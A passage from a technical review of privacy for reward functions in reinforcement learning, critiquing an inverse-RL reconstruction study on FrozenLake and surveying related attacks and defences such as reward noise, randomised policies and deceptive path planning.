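| 76 | 17% | about 0.75 |

The last row uses the noise from the standard formula, which is slightly more than a budget of 1 requires, so the exact budget is below 1. Three values in random order would be in the right order one time in six, or 17%. When the budget is small, the policy is therefore almost independent of the reward, and the linear program can recover almost nothing about the reward from it.

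Releasing only the policy removes information about the reward along with the noise. If the owner released the noisy values, with a standard deviation of 0.2, an attacker could use the Bellman equation to estimate the reward in state 3 as a tenth of that state's noisy value, with an error of about 0.02. With the policy alone, the attacker can't narrow the reward beyond the wedge of feasible rewards. The third argument does show that noise can look large next to the rewards and still leave every action unchanged, because small differences in reward build up into larger differences in value.

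### Close rewards and similar rewards are different things

Chirra and colleagues object to measuring adjacency with an L-norm, because it is a poor measure of how differently two rewards rank policies. For example, the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) are adjacent under Wang and Hegde's definition but give an agent opposite goals, while (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1000) are 999 steps apart even though they rank all policies identically.

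Because of this mismatch, a privacy guarantee can hold while an attacker learns everything of practical interest. Suppose the true reward is (0, 0, 100). In every adjacent reward, states 1 and 2 have at most 1 and state 3 has at least 99, so "always right" is the best policy for all of them. Releasing that policy doesn't help an attacker tell these rewards apart, but it does show that the agent's goal is state 3. The entries would have to change by 45 before any other policy became optimal. At ε = 1, the bound over 45 steps is a factor of about $3 \times 10^{19}$, which is too loose to hide the goal.

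When the rewards are small compared with the adjacency unit, the same definition is very demanding. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, any two reward functions are adjacent in Wang and Hegde's sense. A small ε then hides every difference between them, including which end of the row has the reward, and the usefulness bound applies in full. The objection therefore shows that the strength of a norm-based guarantee depends on the size of the rewards as well as on ε.

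Chirra and colleagues add that many reward functions fit any one policy. A guarantee that hides only small changes in the exact reward values may therefore protect information that the policy would not have revealed anyway.

### What a guarantee over whole rewards rules out

The post-processing guarantee still holds despite these arguments. If training satisfies DP with a small ε and all plausible rewards are adjacent, no attack on the policy can do much better than guessing, whether it uses a better linear program, a Bayesian method or an algorithm not yet invented.

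To put a number on this, suppose the attacker has a prior distribution $\pi(r)$ over rewards and succeeds if the reconstruction is close enough to the truth. Let $\kappa$ be the highest success rate available to someone with the same prior who never sees the policy. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) describes this as the baseline of an oblivious adversary. Choose any reference reward $r^*$ that is at most $D$ steps from every candidate, and let $A$ be the attack. Under pure DP,

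$$\sum_r \pi(r)\Pr[A(\mathcal{M}(r)) \text{ is close to } r] \;\leq\; e^{D\varepsilon}\sum_r \pi(r)\Pr[A(\mathcal{M}(r^*)) \text{ is close to } r] \;\leq\; e^{D\varepsilon}\kappa$$

The first step applies the DP bound to each candidate. In the middle expression, the policy comes from $r^*$ whatever the true reward is. The attacker therefore learns nothing about the true reward from the policy, and the success rate cannot exceed $\kappa$.

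Suppose there are 100 equally likely rewards, all adjacent to one another, and an attacker has to name the right one. A blind guess succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker who sees the policy succeeds at most 1.1% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 2.7% at ε = 1. If the rewards are ten steps from the reference, the bound at ε = 1 exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the attacker's success.

Good reconstruction from a policy with a true, small-ε guarantee therefore has three possible explanations. The rewards may have been many steps apart, so that the effective budget was $D\varepsilon$. The guarantee may have covered something other than the reward, such as a training example or one user. Or the attacker's prior knowledge may explain the result. A poacher who already knows that animals gather near water may find the right valley from a map alone, and a linear program biased toward a single rewarded square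 will do well whenever the true reward has that form. In that last case, the attack's success doesn't show that the policy leaked anything, and running the same attack on a policy unrelated to the true reward would reveal this.

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) criticises earlier bounds for using the prior probability of the most likely secret as the baseline, $\kappa$. If one reward has a prior probability of 50%, then $\kappa$ is at least 0.5 and the bound at ε = 1 is above 100%. An attacker could then reconstruct a one-in-a-million reward without contradicting the bound. The paper instead uses the prior probability of the attacker's particular guess as the baseline.

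How small ε must be also depends on what the attacker wants. Balle and colleagues found that values of ε too large to hide whether a given record was in the data can still prevent someone from reconstructing an unknown record, because there are so many possible records. The same holds for rewards. Suppose a park has 20 areas, each either rich in animals or not, with rewards of 1 and 0. There are about a million possible maps, all adjacent in Wang and Hegde's sense, and if they are equally likely, an attacker at ε = 5 can guess the whole map correctly at most 0.014% of the time. But if exactly one of 100 valleys has the animals, a blind guess is right 1% of the time, and the bound at ε = 5 is above 100%.

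## What happened when private policies were attacked?

Prakash and colleagues tested this protection in a study released in December 2021 and published at the AAAI conference in 2022. They ran Ng and Russell's linear program on policies from eight kinds of private training. The attacker reconstructed the reward no worse under the strictest privacy budget than with no privacy at all, so they concluded that making the policy private does not keep the reward private. But the same result would have appeared if the attack had failed at every budget.

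### The experiment

The test environment was FrozenLake, a standard grid task in which an agent crosses a frozen lake to reach a goal. Prakash and colleagues designed 24 maps, half 5 × 5 and half 10 × 10, with five kinds of cell: safe, frozen, hole, high-reward and goal. The agent has four moves but does not always go in the direction it chooses. If it falls into a hole, it gets a low reward and starts again. The discount factor was 0.99.

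The experiments combined three learning algorithms with several ways of adding noise. One of the algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN), uses a neural network to estimate Q-values.

| Algorithm | Private variants |
|---|---|
| Value iteration | Noisy Bellman update |
| DQN | DP-SGD; DP-SGD with a smoother activation function (tanh); a private version of the Adam optimiser; functional noise |
| PPO | DP-SGD; DP-SGD with tanh; private Adam |

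PPO trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that evaluates them. Prakash and colleagues added noise only to the actor, because earlier work had found that this gave the best performance. But the actor is trained on the critic's evaluations, so information can reach it through the unprotected critic. They mention this possible leakage when explaining why they did not combine PPO with functional noise.

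Each variant trained on every map at nine budgets: 0.1, 0.105, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and infinity (no noise). With ten repeats, there were 17,280 runs, and the experiments took three weeks.

The attacker knew the transition probabilities and the final policy. To compare the recovered reward with the true one, Prakash and colleagues divided each by its own size and computed the L1, L2 and L∞ distances between them. They also counted the cells where their signs differed. If private training protected the reward, the distances should have been largest at ε = 0.1 and shrunk as the noise decreased.

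### What they found

None of the four measures showed a trend with ε on either map size. The L2 distance was smallest for value iteration, larger for PPO and largest for DQN, although all three earned similar returns. Prakash and colleagues read this as a ranking of how well the algorithms protect the reward, and suggest that deep networks learn a more general policy.

Training errors could also explain the ranking. The linear program assumes that the policy is optimal in every cell, and one wrong action can exclude the true reward. A neural network learns mostly from the cells the agent visits, and can choose wrong actions elsewhere without losing much return. Since the curves are flat, the ranking presumably also holds without noise, in which case it reveals little about DP.

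The functional-noise variant, which is Wang and Hegde's method, gave flat lines on every measure and much lower returns than the others. Prakash and colleagues checked their implementation and found no fault. RBC Borealis, a bank's research laboratory, describes the method as protecting the reward function because the reward function reveals users' latent preferences. The method's guarantee covers the whole reward function, so theory predicts poor returns at small privacy budgets. A policy that earns little may also contain little information about the reward, so the flat lines are weak evidence of a leak.

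The most direct evidence that the attack worked is a set of heat maps, which show the true and recovered rewards side by side for four maps. All four reconstructions come from private value iteration:

- On the first map, which is 5 × 5, a bar of obstacles on the right shows up clearly in the reconstruction.
- On the second, also 5 × 5, the reconstruction has a rewarding path along the edges, but it also gives a high reward to a dead end in the bottom-right corner.
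- On the third, which is 10 × 10, the rewarding blocks inside a maze are visible.
- On the fourth, also 10 × 10, the agent keeps to the edges, and the reconstruction of the centre is poor.

These pictures make it less likely that the attack failed everywhere. But they cover only four of the 24 maps and one of the eight variants, and Prakash and colleagues do not give the privacy budget behind them. The attacker also knew a lot about the maps in advance. If the transition probabilities include the return to the start after a fall, the attacker could use them to locate every hole without seeing the policy, so the obstacle bar in the first reconstruction may come partly from the map rather than from the policy.

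### How much noise there was

Prakash and colleagues list the standard deviation of the noise at each budget. For DQN and PPO, these figures are multiples of the limit on the gradient's size, so they cannot be compared with those for value iteration. The table adds two calculations for value iteration.

| Stated ε | Value iteration: listed noise | Value iteration: noise from the standard formula | Value iteration: ε that the listed noise guarantees over 10,000 rounds | DQN and PPO: listed noise |
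|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,080 | 45.6 | 0.15 | 94,229 |
| 0.105 | 1,887 | 43.4 | 0.17 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 520 | 22.8 | 0.7 | 22.75 |
| 0.5 | 83.2 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 9.89 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 4.6 | 31 | 5.38 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 270 | 3.03 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 7,800 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 115,000 | 1.0 |

The noise levels listed for value iteration seem to come from the wrong formula. Under the standard formula, making the privacy budget ε ten times smaller makes the noise ten times larger, but the listed noise is a hundred times larger at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 1. The listed values match the formula's variance, the square of the standard deviation, with a sensitivity of 1.05 and δ = $10^{-4}$. If the experiments used them as standard deviations, the policies got far more noise than intended at small budgets and too little at large ones.

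The sensitivity of 1.05 is also wrong for the final values. Suppose the agent can stay in a corner cell by pushing against the wall. Adding 1 to that cell's reward then adds $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ to its value and nearly as much to the values of cells from which the agent can walk there. On an empty 5 × 5 grid where every reward starts at zero and every move succeeds, the 25 values change by an L2 distance of about 480.

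The noise also has to cover every round of updates. Prakash and colleagues stopped value iteration when the values changed by less than $10^{-10}$, or after 10,000 rounds. Fresh noise in every round keeps the values from settling, so the private version would normally run for all 10,000 rounds. The fourth column of the table gives the guarantee for rewards one adjacency step apart, with δ = $10^{-5}$ and assuming every round is public. The guarantee is close to the stated budget when that budget is 0.1, but useless when it is 10.

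In the DQN and PPO figures, lowering the budget from 0.105 to 0.1 multiplies the noise by more than 600, when a change of that size should need only about 5% more. Prakash and colleagues report that adding any more noise made the budget zero. The jump in noise probably comes from the software that converted noise into budgets, which can be inaccurate near the lowest value it can report.

### Did the attack always work, or never?

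A flat curve could mean that the attack recovers the reward regardless of the noise, or that it recovers nothing even without noise. Telling these apart requires a chance baseline, the distance an attacker would get without seeing a relevant policy. Prakash and colleagues did not run one, but they could have done so without further training by comparing each recovered reward with the true rewards of other maps of the same size. With 12 maps of each size, that gives 132 mismatched pairs per size.

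The value-iteration runs at ε = 0.1 could serve as a rough substitute. Neighbouring cells usually differ in value by about as much as the rewards do, because the agent can step from one to the other. With noise of 2,080 on every value, the move that looked best would be almost random unless the rewards were in the hundreds or more. Such a policy contains almost no information about the reward, so no attack could succeed on it.

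If the noise was as large as listed, the distances at ε = 0.1 were near chance level. Since the curve is flat, the distances without noise were also near chance level, so the attack failed even on unprotected policies. The other possibility is that the noise did not affect the policies as intended. The returns would help settle this, because value iteration should do very badly at ε = 0.1 if the noise was that large. Prakash and colleagues discuss how returns differ between algorithms, but not how they change with the budget.

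### Why the distances could hide a success

Even a successful attack might have produced flat curves, because plain distances penalise harmless shifts in the reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 in one cell and 0 elsewhere, and the attacker recovers 1 in that cell and −1 everywhere else. The recovered reward still ranks every policy correctly if the task never ends. The problem gets worse on larger grids: the L2 distance was 0.92 with three states, but it is 1.26 on a 5 × 5 grid and 1.34 on a 10 × 10 grid, close to the 1.41 typical of unrelated rewards.

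A constant reward of 1 would get the same scores. The L2 distance did differ between value iteration and DQN, so it depends on something in the policies, but that could be the number of wrong actions. EPIC or Pearson correlation would have been unaffected by the constant shift.

### A possible fault in the solver

Prakash and colleagues used Alger's (2017) public code to solve the linear program. The code accepts only one action per state, so it cannot use the action probabilities in a PPO policy, which reveal much more about the reward than the most probable action alone.

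The code also appears to contain an error. In Ng and Russell's condition, each row of the matrix $P_\pi$ comes from the action that the policy prescribes in that row's state. When Alger's code writes the constraints for state $s$, it takes every row from the action prescribed in $s$, which amounts to assuming that the agent will repeat that action forever. Ng and Russell simplify their notation by relabelling the actions so that the prescribed one is always $a_1$, and skipping this relabelling would produce the same error.

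The error has no effect on "always right" in the three-state example, because the prescribed action is the same everywhere. Now suppose the true reward is (0, 1, 0.5). The best policy is to go right in states 1 and 2 and left in state 3. The correct constraints reduce to $R_2 \geq R_3 \geq R_1$, which the true reward satisfies. The code's constraints are

$$-R_1 + 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3 \geq 0$$
$$-R_1 - 0.9R_2 + 1.9R_3 \geq 0$$
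$$0.9R_1 + 0.1R_2 - R_3 \geq 0$$

The true reward gives −0.4 in the third line, so the code rules it out. Only constant rewards satisfy all three constraints, and with any positive penalty weight λ the program returns a reward of zero. The attack therefore fails completely on a policy that the correct program could have used.

The faulty constraints could matter a great deal in FrozenLake, because most routes across a grid involve more than one direction. An agent that repeats one move ends up against a wall and stays there, so with a discount factor of 0.99 these constraints give edge cells far more weight than cells along the way. That might explain the bright edges and the false reward in the corner of the second heat map, though ordinary ambiguity in the reward could also produce them. This assumes that Prakash and colleagues ran the code unchanged.

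They do not report λ or the bound on the rewards either. Alger's example script uses λ = 5, a reward bound of 1 and a discount factor of 0.2. In the three-state example, λ = 5 is above the threshold of 3.8, so even the correct program returns zero.

### Nearly identical reconstructions

Prakash and colleagues repeated each experiment to account for randomness in the noise and the training, but the results hardly varied. For private value iteration on a 10 × 10 map at ε = 0.5, the variance of each cell's recovered reward over 20 runs was about $10^{-19}$, or a standard deviation of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$. They found the same for PPO on a 5 × 5 map, and similar results in most other cases.

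They present this as a sign that the reconstruction is stable. But the listed noise for value iteration at this budget has a standard deviation of 83, and 20 independent draws of it should produce many different policies. Several things could explain the agreement:

- *The runs may have used the same noise.* The paper reports a fixed random seed of 0. If the program reset the seed before each run, the repeats were copies of one run.
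- *The noise may not have changed the policy.* This could happen if the rewards were very large or if the noise did not reach the step that chooses actions.
- *The solver may have returned the same answer for different policies.* It would do this if λ was too high or if only constant rewards met the constraints. The recovered reward would then be zero apart from rounding errors, and dividing it by its own tiny size would turn those errors into a full-sized reward.

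The last explanation would also account for the flat curves, but it is hard to reconcile with the recognisable heat maps unless those came from other settings. The published figures are not enough to tell which of the three explanations is right. One could find out by rerunning the experiment with recorded seeds and counting how many distinct policies appear at each budget.

### The reply, and later work

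Prakash and colleagues anticipate the objection that their result is an experimental error. They reply that they tested their code thoroughly, ran many experiments and found similar distances with and without privacy.

The last point does not answer the objection. A similar distance at ε = ∞ shows that the noise did not make the measured reconstruction worse, but not that the reconstruction was good without noise, since a faulty solver or an unsuitable distance measure would affect the private and non-private runs equally. Answering the objection would require showing that the attack beats chance on non-private policies, and then that it still does so as the noise increases.

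Prakash later extended the experiment to mountain car, which has continuous states, using a second method based on linear programming. IIIT Hyderabad's *Kritika Prakash*, a summary of the resulting thesis, reports the same lack of trend. A fault specific to the FrozenLake solver is therefore a less likely cause of the flat curves, but the summary mentions no chance baseline for this task either.

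No other group appears to have published a replication. Chirra and colleagues, including Praveen Paruchuri from the original team, cite the finding as a reason to doubt DP methods. In their own work, they switched to EPIC, Pearson correlation and the return of a policy trained on the recovered reward.

The theory already shows that some private policies must leak information about the reward, such as those whose guarantee covers only individual records. The FrozenLake study adds little to this because it does not measure how much an attacker learns. Its flat curves are also not evidence that a correct guarantee over whole rewards would fail.

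### Recovering the map instead of the reward

An earlier attack, in *How You Act Tells a Lot* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2019), had stronger controls, but its targets had no privacy protection. It reversed the usual IRL problem. The attacker knows the reward and the policy and tries to recover the transition probabilities, which in a navigation task amount to a floor plan.

The research started from the observation that an agent trained to cross a grid kept following the same winding path after all the obstacles were removed. The agent had memorised the map, so its actions revealed where the obstacles had been.

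The attack uses a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters its best guesses:

1. Generate random floor plans that obey known rules, such as walls one cell thick and no closed-off rooms.
2. Train a policy on each plan and count how often it acts as the target policy does.
3. Keep the best plans. Make new ones by joining parts of two good plans and flipping each cell with a probability of 5%.
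4. Repeat the search with eight random seeds and report the plan with the highest score.

Pan and colleagues tried this on 20 floor plans of 7 × 7 cells. The target agents sensed only the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. The table gives the share of cells that each method correctly identified as wall or free space.

| Target policy | Random search | Search by reinforcement learning | Genetic algorithm |
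|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, one action per state | 61.31% | 81.63% | 89.55% |
| Policy gradient, action probabilities | 68.55% | 71.42% | 95.83% |

For the policy-gradient agents, the genetic algorithm got about two of the 49 cells wrong, compared with about 15 for random search. The comparison is fair because all three methods had similar running times, and it shows the attack found real information. Action probabilities also revealed more than single actions did, as they do in IRL.

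Recovering a floor plan from a policy, like recovering a reward, has many solutions. When the targets were DQN policies, candidate floor plans matched the target's actions well but were correct in only about 70% of cells on average, so quite different floor plans must produce similar policies.

A second attack identifies which of several known environments a policy was trained in. The attacker trains "shadow" policies in each candidate environment, records how well each one performs in all of them, and trains a classifier on the results. The classifier labels the target policy based on its scores in the same environments. It identified the right candidate in 81.3% of cases for a simulated hopping robot and 82.3% for a running one, each with six candidates. Its accuracy was 88.9% for a walking robot with nine candidates and 94.3% for a racing car with five road surfaces. Random guessing would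 be right between 11% and 20% of the time.

The same design would work for testing reward privacy. An experimenter could fix one map, choose 12 reward functions and train shadow policies for each. A blind guess at the reward behind a new policy would be right 8.3% of the time. If the rewards were all adjacent, a pure DP guarantee would cap the attacker's success rate at 9.2% for ε = 0.1 and 22.7% for ε = 1. A higher rate would prove that the guarantee was false. The test would not require a measure of distance between rewards.

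### Attacks on shared gradients

Prakash and colleagues set the noise on the assumption that an attacker might see every step of training, but the attack they ran used only the finished policy. Two recent attacks show how much more an attacker can learn from the training steps. Both target systems in which several agents train on private data and send gradients to a central server.

In *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, He and Anle (2025) reconstruct individual records, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Their attacker starts with a random guess at the record, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until its gradient matches the real one.

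The attack is difficult because different records can produce the same gradient. The reward and the next state affect the gradient only through the target value, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. In the three-state example, suppose the network's current values for states 1, 2 and 3 are 8.1, 9 and 10. Collecting a reward of 1 in state 3 and staying there gives a target of $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. A reward of 1.9 followed by a move to state 2 gives the same target, as does a reward of 2.71 followed by a move to state 1.

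He and Anle therefore penalise guesses that conflict with what the attacker already knows. One penalty keeps states close to typical ones, another keeps rewards within a plausible range, and a third keeps the next state consistent with a model of the environment. In the example, only the true record remains once the attacker knows that no reward exceeds 1. The attacker needs some private data to begin with, which He and Anle limit to 0.3% of the training set. They report successful reconstructions in control and driving tasks.

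In *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*, Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026) use gradients to reconstruct what a robot saw and did. Their method, TRACE, processes a series of gradients in order and uses each reconstructed camera image to help reconstruct the next.

The actions are the easiest part to recover, because the gradient entry for the chosen action has the opposite sign from the others, whether the action turned out well or badly. For example, if a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the agent takes the second, the gradient with respect to the three output scores is proportional to (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). Bhujel and colleagues prove that the recovery is exact when the bonus for randomness is small enough.

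In scenes it was not trained on, the TRACE attack recovered the actions almost perfectly and took 3 to 4.5 milliseconds per image. The reconstructed images had a signal-to-noise ratio of 18.8 decibels, or a typical error of about 11% of the brightness range. The attack requires the server to receive each robot's gradients separately and in order, and to have similar trajectories for training the attack. Combining the gradients cryptographically before the server receives them would block the attack, and sending only the total of several updates may weaken it.

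Bhujel and colleagues suggest that defences may need to protect the whole sequence. *Rethinking Privacy in RL for Sequential Decision-making in the Age of LLMs (2025)* makes a similar argument about privacy methods in general. Most of these methods come from supervised learning, where data points are usually independent, but the steps of a trajectory depend on one another.

### Identifying the training data

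A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in the training data. TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning models are prone to membership inference attacks* (2022) describes a study from McGill University, Mila and the University of Waterloo in which such attacks worked against deep reinforcement learning. Rio and colleagues cite work from 2023 that used the links between successive steps to identify whole training trajectories, even though the attacker could only query the policy.

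The same weakness affects models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models (2026)* found that attackers could do well at identifying training data using only the actions a model generated. For a robot trained in homes or hospitals, this could reveal whose routines were in the data. It was difficult to reduce the leak without making the robot worse at its tasks.

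Private training has worked more clearly against membership attacks on language models. *Leaky Students (2026)* studied small models that learn from a larger model with access to reference answers. The small models generated their own text during training and never received the reference answers as input, yet their text still revealed which examples had been in the training data. DP-LoRA, which applies private training to a small set of added parameters, reduced the attack's accuracy to near chance, but the models also improved less from training. The privacy guarantee covers individual training examples, which are what a membership attack tries to identify, but it does not cover the reward function that a reconstruction attack tries to recover from a policy trained with DP-SGD.

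## What can hide a reward function, and at what cost?

An owner whose agent acts in public can add noise to the reward before planning, make the agent's actions more random, or have the agent spend part of its time on a false goal. Only adding noise to the reward provides a differential privacy guarantee. The other two methods guarantee a minimum return at best.

### Noise on the reward

Benvenuti and colleagues write the reward function as a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action. They add independent Gaussian noise to each number and then plan as usual with the noisy rewards. Two reward functions are adjacent if they differ in a single entry, by at most $b$. The noise needs a standard deviation of at least

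$$\sigma = \frac{b}{2\varepsilon}\left(q + \sqrt{q^2 + 2\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $q$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. The guarantee covers the noisy rewards. By post-processing, it also covers the policy, the agent's behaviour and any reward that an observer reconstructs from them.

In the three-state example, $b = 1$, ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$ give reward noise with a standard deviation of 4.4. Noise on the final values needed a standard deviation of about 76 for a similar guarantee, because planning turns a small change in reward into a large change in value. With the reward noise, the planner returns "always right" about 38% of the time when the true reward is (0, 0, 1) and about 28% of the time when it is (1, 0, 0). An observer who sees "always right" so learns very little about which end has the reward, but the owner gets the best policy in fewer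 than four runs out of ten.

Benvenuti and colleagues designed the method for teams of agents and compared two places to add the noise. Each agent can add noise to its own rewards before sending them to a central planner, or the planner can collect the true rewards and add noise to the team's joint reward table. The first option does not require anyone to trust the planner, and it needs less noise. The joint reward for a combination of actions is the average of the agents' rewards, so one entry in an agent's table affects a joint entry for every combination of the other agents' actions, or 262,144 entries with ten agents and four actions each.

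The table shows the noise at ε = 1. The last column corrects the joint noise given by Benvenuti and colleagues. They scale it with the number of copies, but the Gaussian formula uses only the L2 size of the change, which grows with the square root of that number.

| Agents | Noise on each agent's rewards | Noise on the joint table | Joint noise actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
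| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 129 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 66,174 | 129 |

Individual noise is still the better choice for large teams, though by a much smaller factor than the published figures suggest.

### Keeping goals and hazards in place

Noise can make a hazard look like a goal. Benvenuti and colleagues therefore show that the probability that the goals still have the highest rewards after the noise is at most $\Phi(g/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma))$, where $g$ is the gap between the lowest reward among the goals and the highest reward elsewhere, and Φ is the normal distribution function. A similar bound applies to states the agent should avoid. A designer can widen the gap to preserve a goal or narrow it to make the goal more likely to change.

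The bound is an upper limit, so it cannot guarantee that a hazard will remain a hazard. It compares only the closest pair of entries, but a goal must have a higher reward than every other entry. In one published test, each agent's table had 1,280 entries, with a reward of 5 for the goal and −1 for everything else. At ε = 1 the bound is 99.6%, but the chance that the goal's reward exceeds all 1,279 others is only about two in three. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 63% and the actual chance is about 0.3%. These figures use the noise level implied by the published bounds ($b = 1$ and δ = 0.1), although the description of the test gives $b = 2$.

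### What ε = 1.3 hides

In that test, two agents on a 4 × 4 grid had to occupy the same corner cell at the same time, and each move had a 10% chance of slipping. Benvenuti and colleagues measured the "cost of privacy", a quantity they take from Gohari and colleagues. Here it is the value lost, under the true reward, by using the private policy instead of the best one. At ε = 1.3 the average loss was about 5%, and planning took 0.016% more computation. The increase in computation is small because noise makes the largest rewards only slightly larger, so value iteration needs few extra rounds.

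If only one entry changes, by at most $b$, an attacker who initially thinks both versions equally likely can identify the one the owner used at most 65% of the time. With $b = 2$, this protects whether the goal's reward is 5 or 3, but not the goal's location, because moving the goal changes two entries by 6 each in both agents' tables, which is six adjacency steps per table. A policy that loses only 5% of its value must also take both agents to the goal in most runs, so anyone watching them can see where it is.

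The next table compares the reported losses with how well the goal's location is protected. The last column gives the highest possible success rate, for $b = 2$ and δ = 0.1, of an attacker who sees both agents' noisy rewards and guesses which of two equally likely cells is the goal. The planner computes both policies from these noisy rewards, so an attacker who sees only the policies cannot do better.

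| ε | Reward at the goal | Average loss | Attacker's highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 5 | 5% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 108% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 1.5% | 97% |

A loss above 100% means that the private policy's value was negative. In the last row, the large gap between rewards protects performance by making the goal stand out from the noise, which also exposes the goal to observers. Benvenuti and colleagues present this row as evidence that a large gap makes performance robust to privacy. A δ of 0.1 is also very loose. At ε = 1.3, the more usual $10^{-5}$ would require about 2.6 times as much noise.

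In another simulation, a vehicle followed waypoints chosen with noisy rewards until it was 80 km from its target, then switched the noise off. When the vehicle instead flew straight to the target, an adversary extrapolating its path identified the target while the vehicle was still 101.5 km away. At ε = 0.2, the vehicle got 54 km closer before the adversary identified the target. The waypoints may explain part of this improvement, because the vehicle that flew straight did not use any. The adversary also did not use IRL.

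An owner who wants to hide the whole function must treat any two reward tables as adjacent. The noise then grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. For a table with 1,280 entries, this is a factor of 36, which would raise the noise at ε = 1.3 from 2.6 to 92, far above the goal's reward of 5. One method avoids this by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and adding noise only to the weights. It also averages the rewards of many users, which reduces the noise further but does not help an owner with a single secret reward.

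### Random actions

Maximum-entropy intentional randomisation (MEIR), which Praveen Paruchuri and others proposed in 2006, tries to give observers as little information as possible while keeping the return above a floor. It solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathcal{H}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \geq E_{\min}$$

where $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the discounted entropy of the agent's choices and $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ is the return. A low floor produces an agent that looks almost aimless. Chirra and colleagues prove that the method nevertheless leaks the order in which the reward ranks all policies, for any floor above the return of a uniformly random agent:

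1. The return constraint has a multiplier $\lambda$, so the solution also maximises $\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$. It is therefore the entropy-regularised policy for the reward $\lambda r$ with temperature 1. Lowering the floor only lowers $\lambda$.
2. An observer who knows the full policy runs maximum causal entropy IRL, which finds a reward $\tilde r$ with the same entropy-regularised policy.
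3. Two rewards with the same entropy-regularised policy differ only by potential shaping. Neither shaping nor multiplication by a positive $\lambda$ changes the order of policies, so $\tilde r$ ranks them exactly as $r$ does.

If a uniformly random agent meets the floor, $\lambda$ is zero and the reward drops out of the problem. The agent's behavior then reveals nothing about the reward, but the agent no longer pursues its goal.

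Suppose the owner of the three-state system sets the floor so low that $\lambda = 0.1$. The agent then goes right with probability 51% in state 1, 54% in state 2 and 53% in state 3. An attacker who has the policy can take the log odds and solve the Bellman equations as before. This gives the true reward up to scale and shift: $c$ in states 1 and 2 and $c + 0.1$ in state 3, for some unknown constant $c$. An attacker who can only watch the agent needs more than 5,000 visits to state 1 before the difference from 50% reaches twice the sampling error.

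In larger environments, a few demonstrations can reveal more than this because each one involves many choices. Chirra and colleagues gave an observer ten demonstrations from randomised agents, then trained a new policy on the recovered reward. The new policy earned almost as much as the optimal one, even when the floor was very low.

MEIR makes the agent's next action hard to predict, but the owner wants to hide the reward. Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, instead measure the entropy of the secret given what the observer sees. They maximise this entropy subject to a minimum level of performance, and assume that the observer knows both the policy and the dynamics. They prove that a policy with some memory can hide more than one that depends only on the current state.

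### Keeping several destinations plausible

Hiding a goal during a single journey is easier than hiding it over many. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, study an observer who has a short list of possible reward functions, such as three destinations in a city, and watches one trip. They model the observer's belief in candidate $r_i$ as

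$$P(r_i \mid \text{path}) \propto P(r_i)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{(s,a)} \big[Q_i(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q_i(s,a')\big]\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the steps so far. A step that is optimal for a candidate adds zero, and a detour counts against it.

Their ambiguity model considers only actions that make progress towards the real goal and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. It drops a false destination once the agent has clearly turned away from it. Their irrationality model adds a bonus for paths that make little sense for any destination. Neither can hide much in the three-state example. If the agent starts in state 2 and the candidate rewards are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), moving right is optimal under the first and 1.71 worse than optimal under the second. After one move, the observer's probability that state 3 is the goal rises from 50% to 85%.

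On larger maps, both models made the true goal harder for an algorithm to identify. Liu and colleagues scored each path by how much more probable the leading false goal looked than the true one, averaged over the journey, so a negative score means the true goal looked more probable on average. Honest agents scored −0.24, the ambiguity model −0.16 and the strongest irrationality setting −0.009. Even that setting only brought the observer to about an even split between the true goal and the leading false one, and on some maps it made the path more than four times as long.

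The researchers then showed partial paths to 69 people recruited online and told them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the path, the participants' guesses were close to random, even for honest agents. The deceptive models worked better with five possible destinations than with three. With three destinations, after three-quarters of the path, participants did better against the ambiguity model than against the honest agent by less than three percentage points, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise. The warning made people suspicious of honest agents early in the journey. The participants had little at stake, since they earned $4 for the whole task.

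None of this helps once an observer has seen several complete trips. As Chirra and colleagues point out, every trip ends at the goal.

### Max Misinformation

Chirra and colleagues propose a method that sends the agent to places it has no reason to visit. The owner first computes an "anti-reward" $r^-$, which is high for behaviour unlike the optimal policy. Max Misinformation then solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^-] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \geq E_{\min}$$

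This problem is a linear program when written in terms of occupancy frequencies. The owner can choose the minimum return directly, whereas the return is not easy to work out from a privacy budget.

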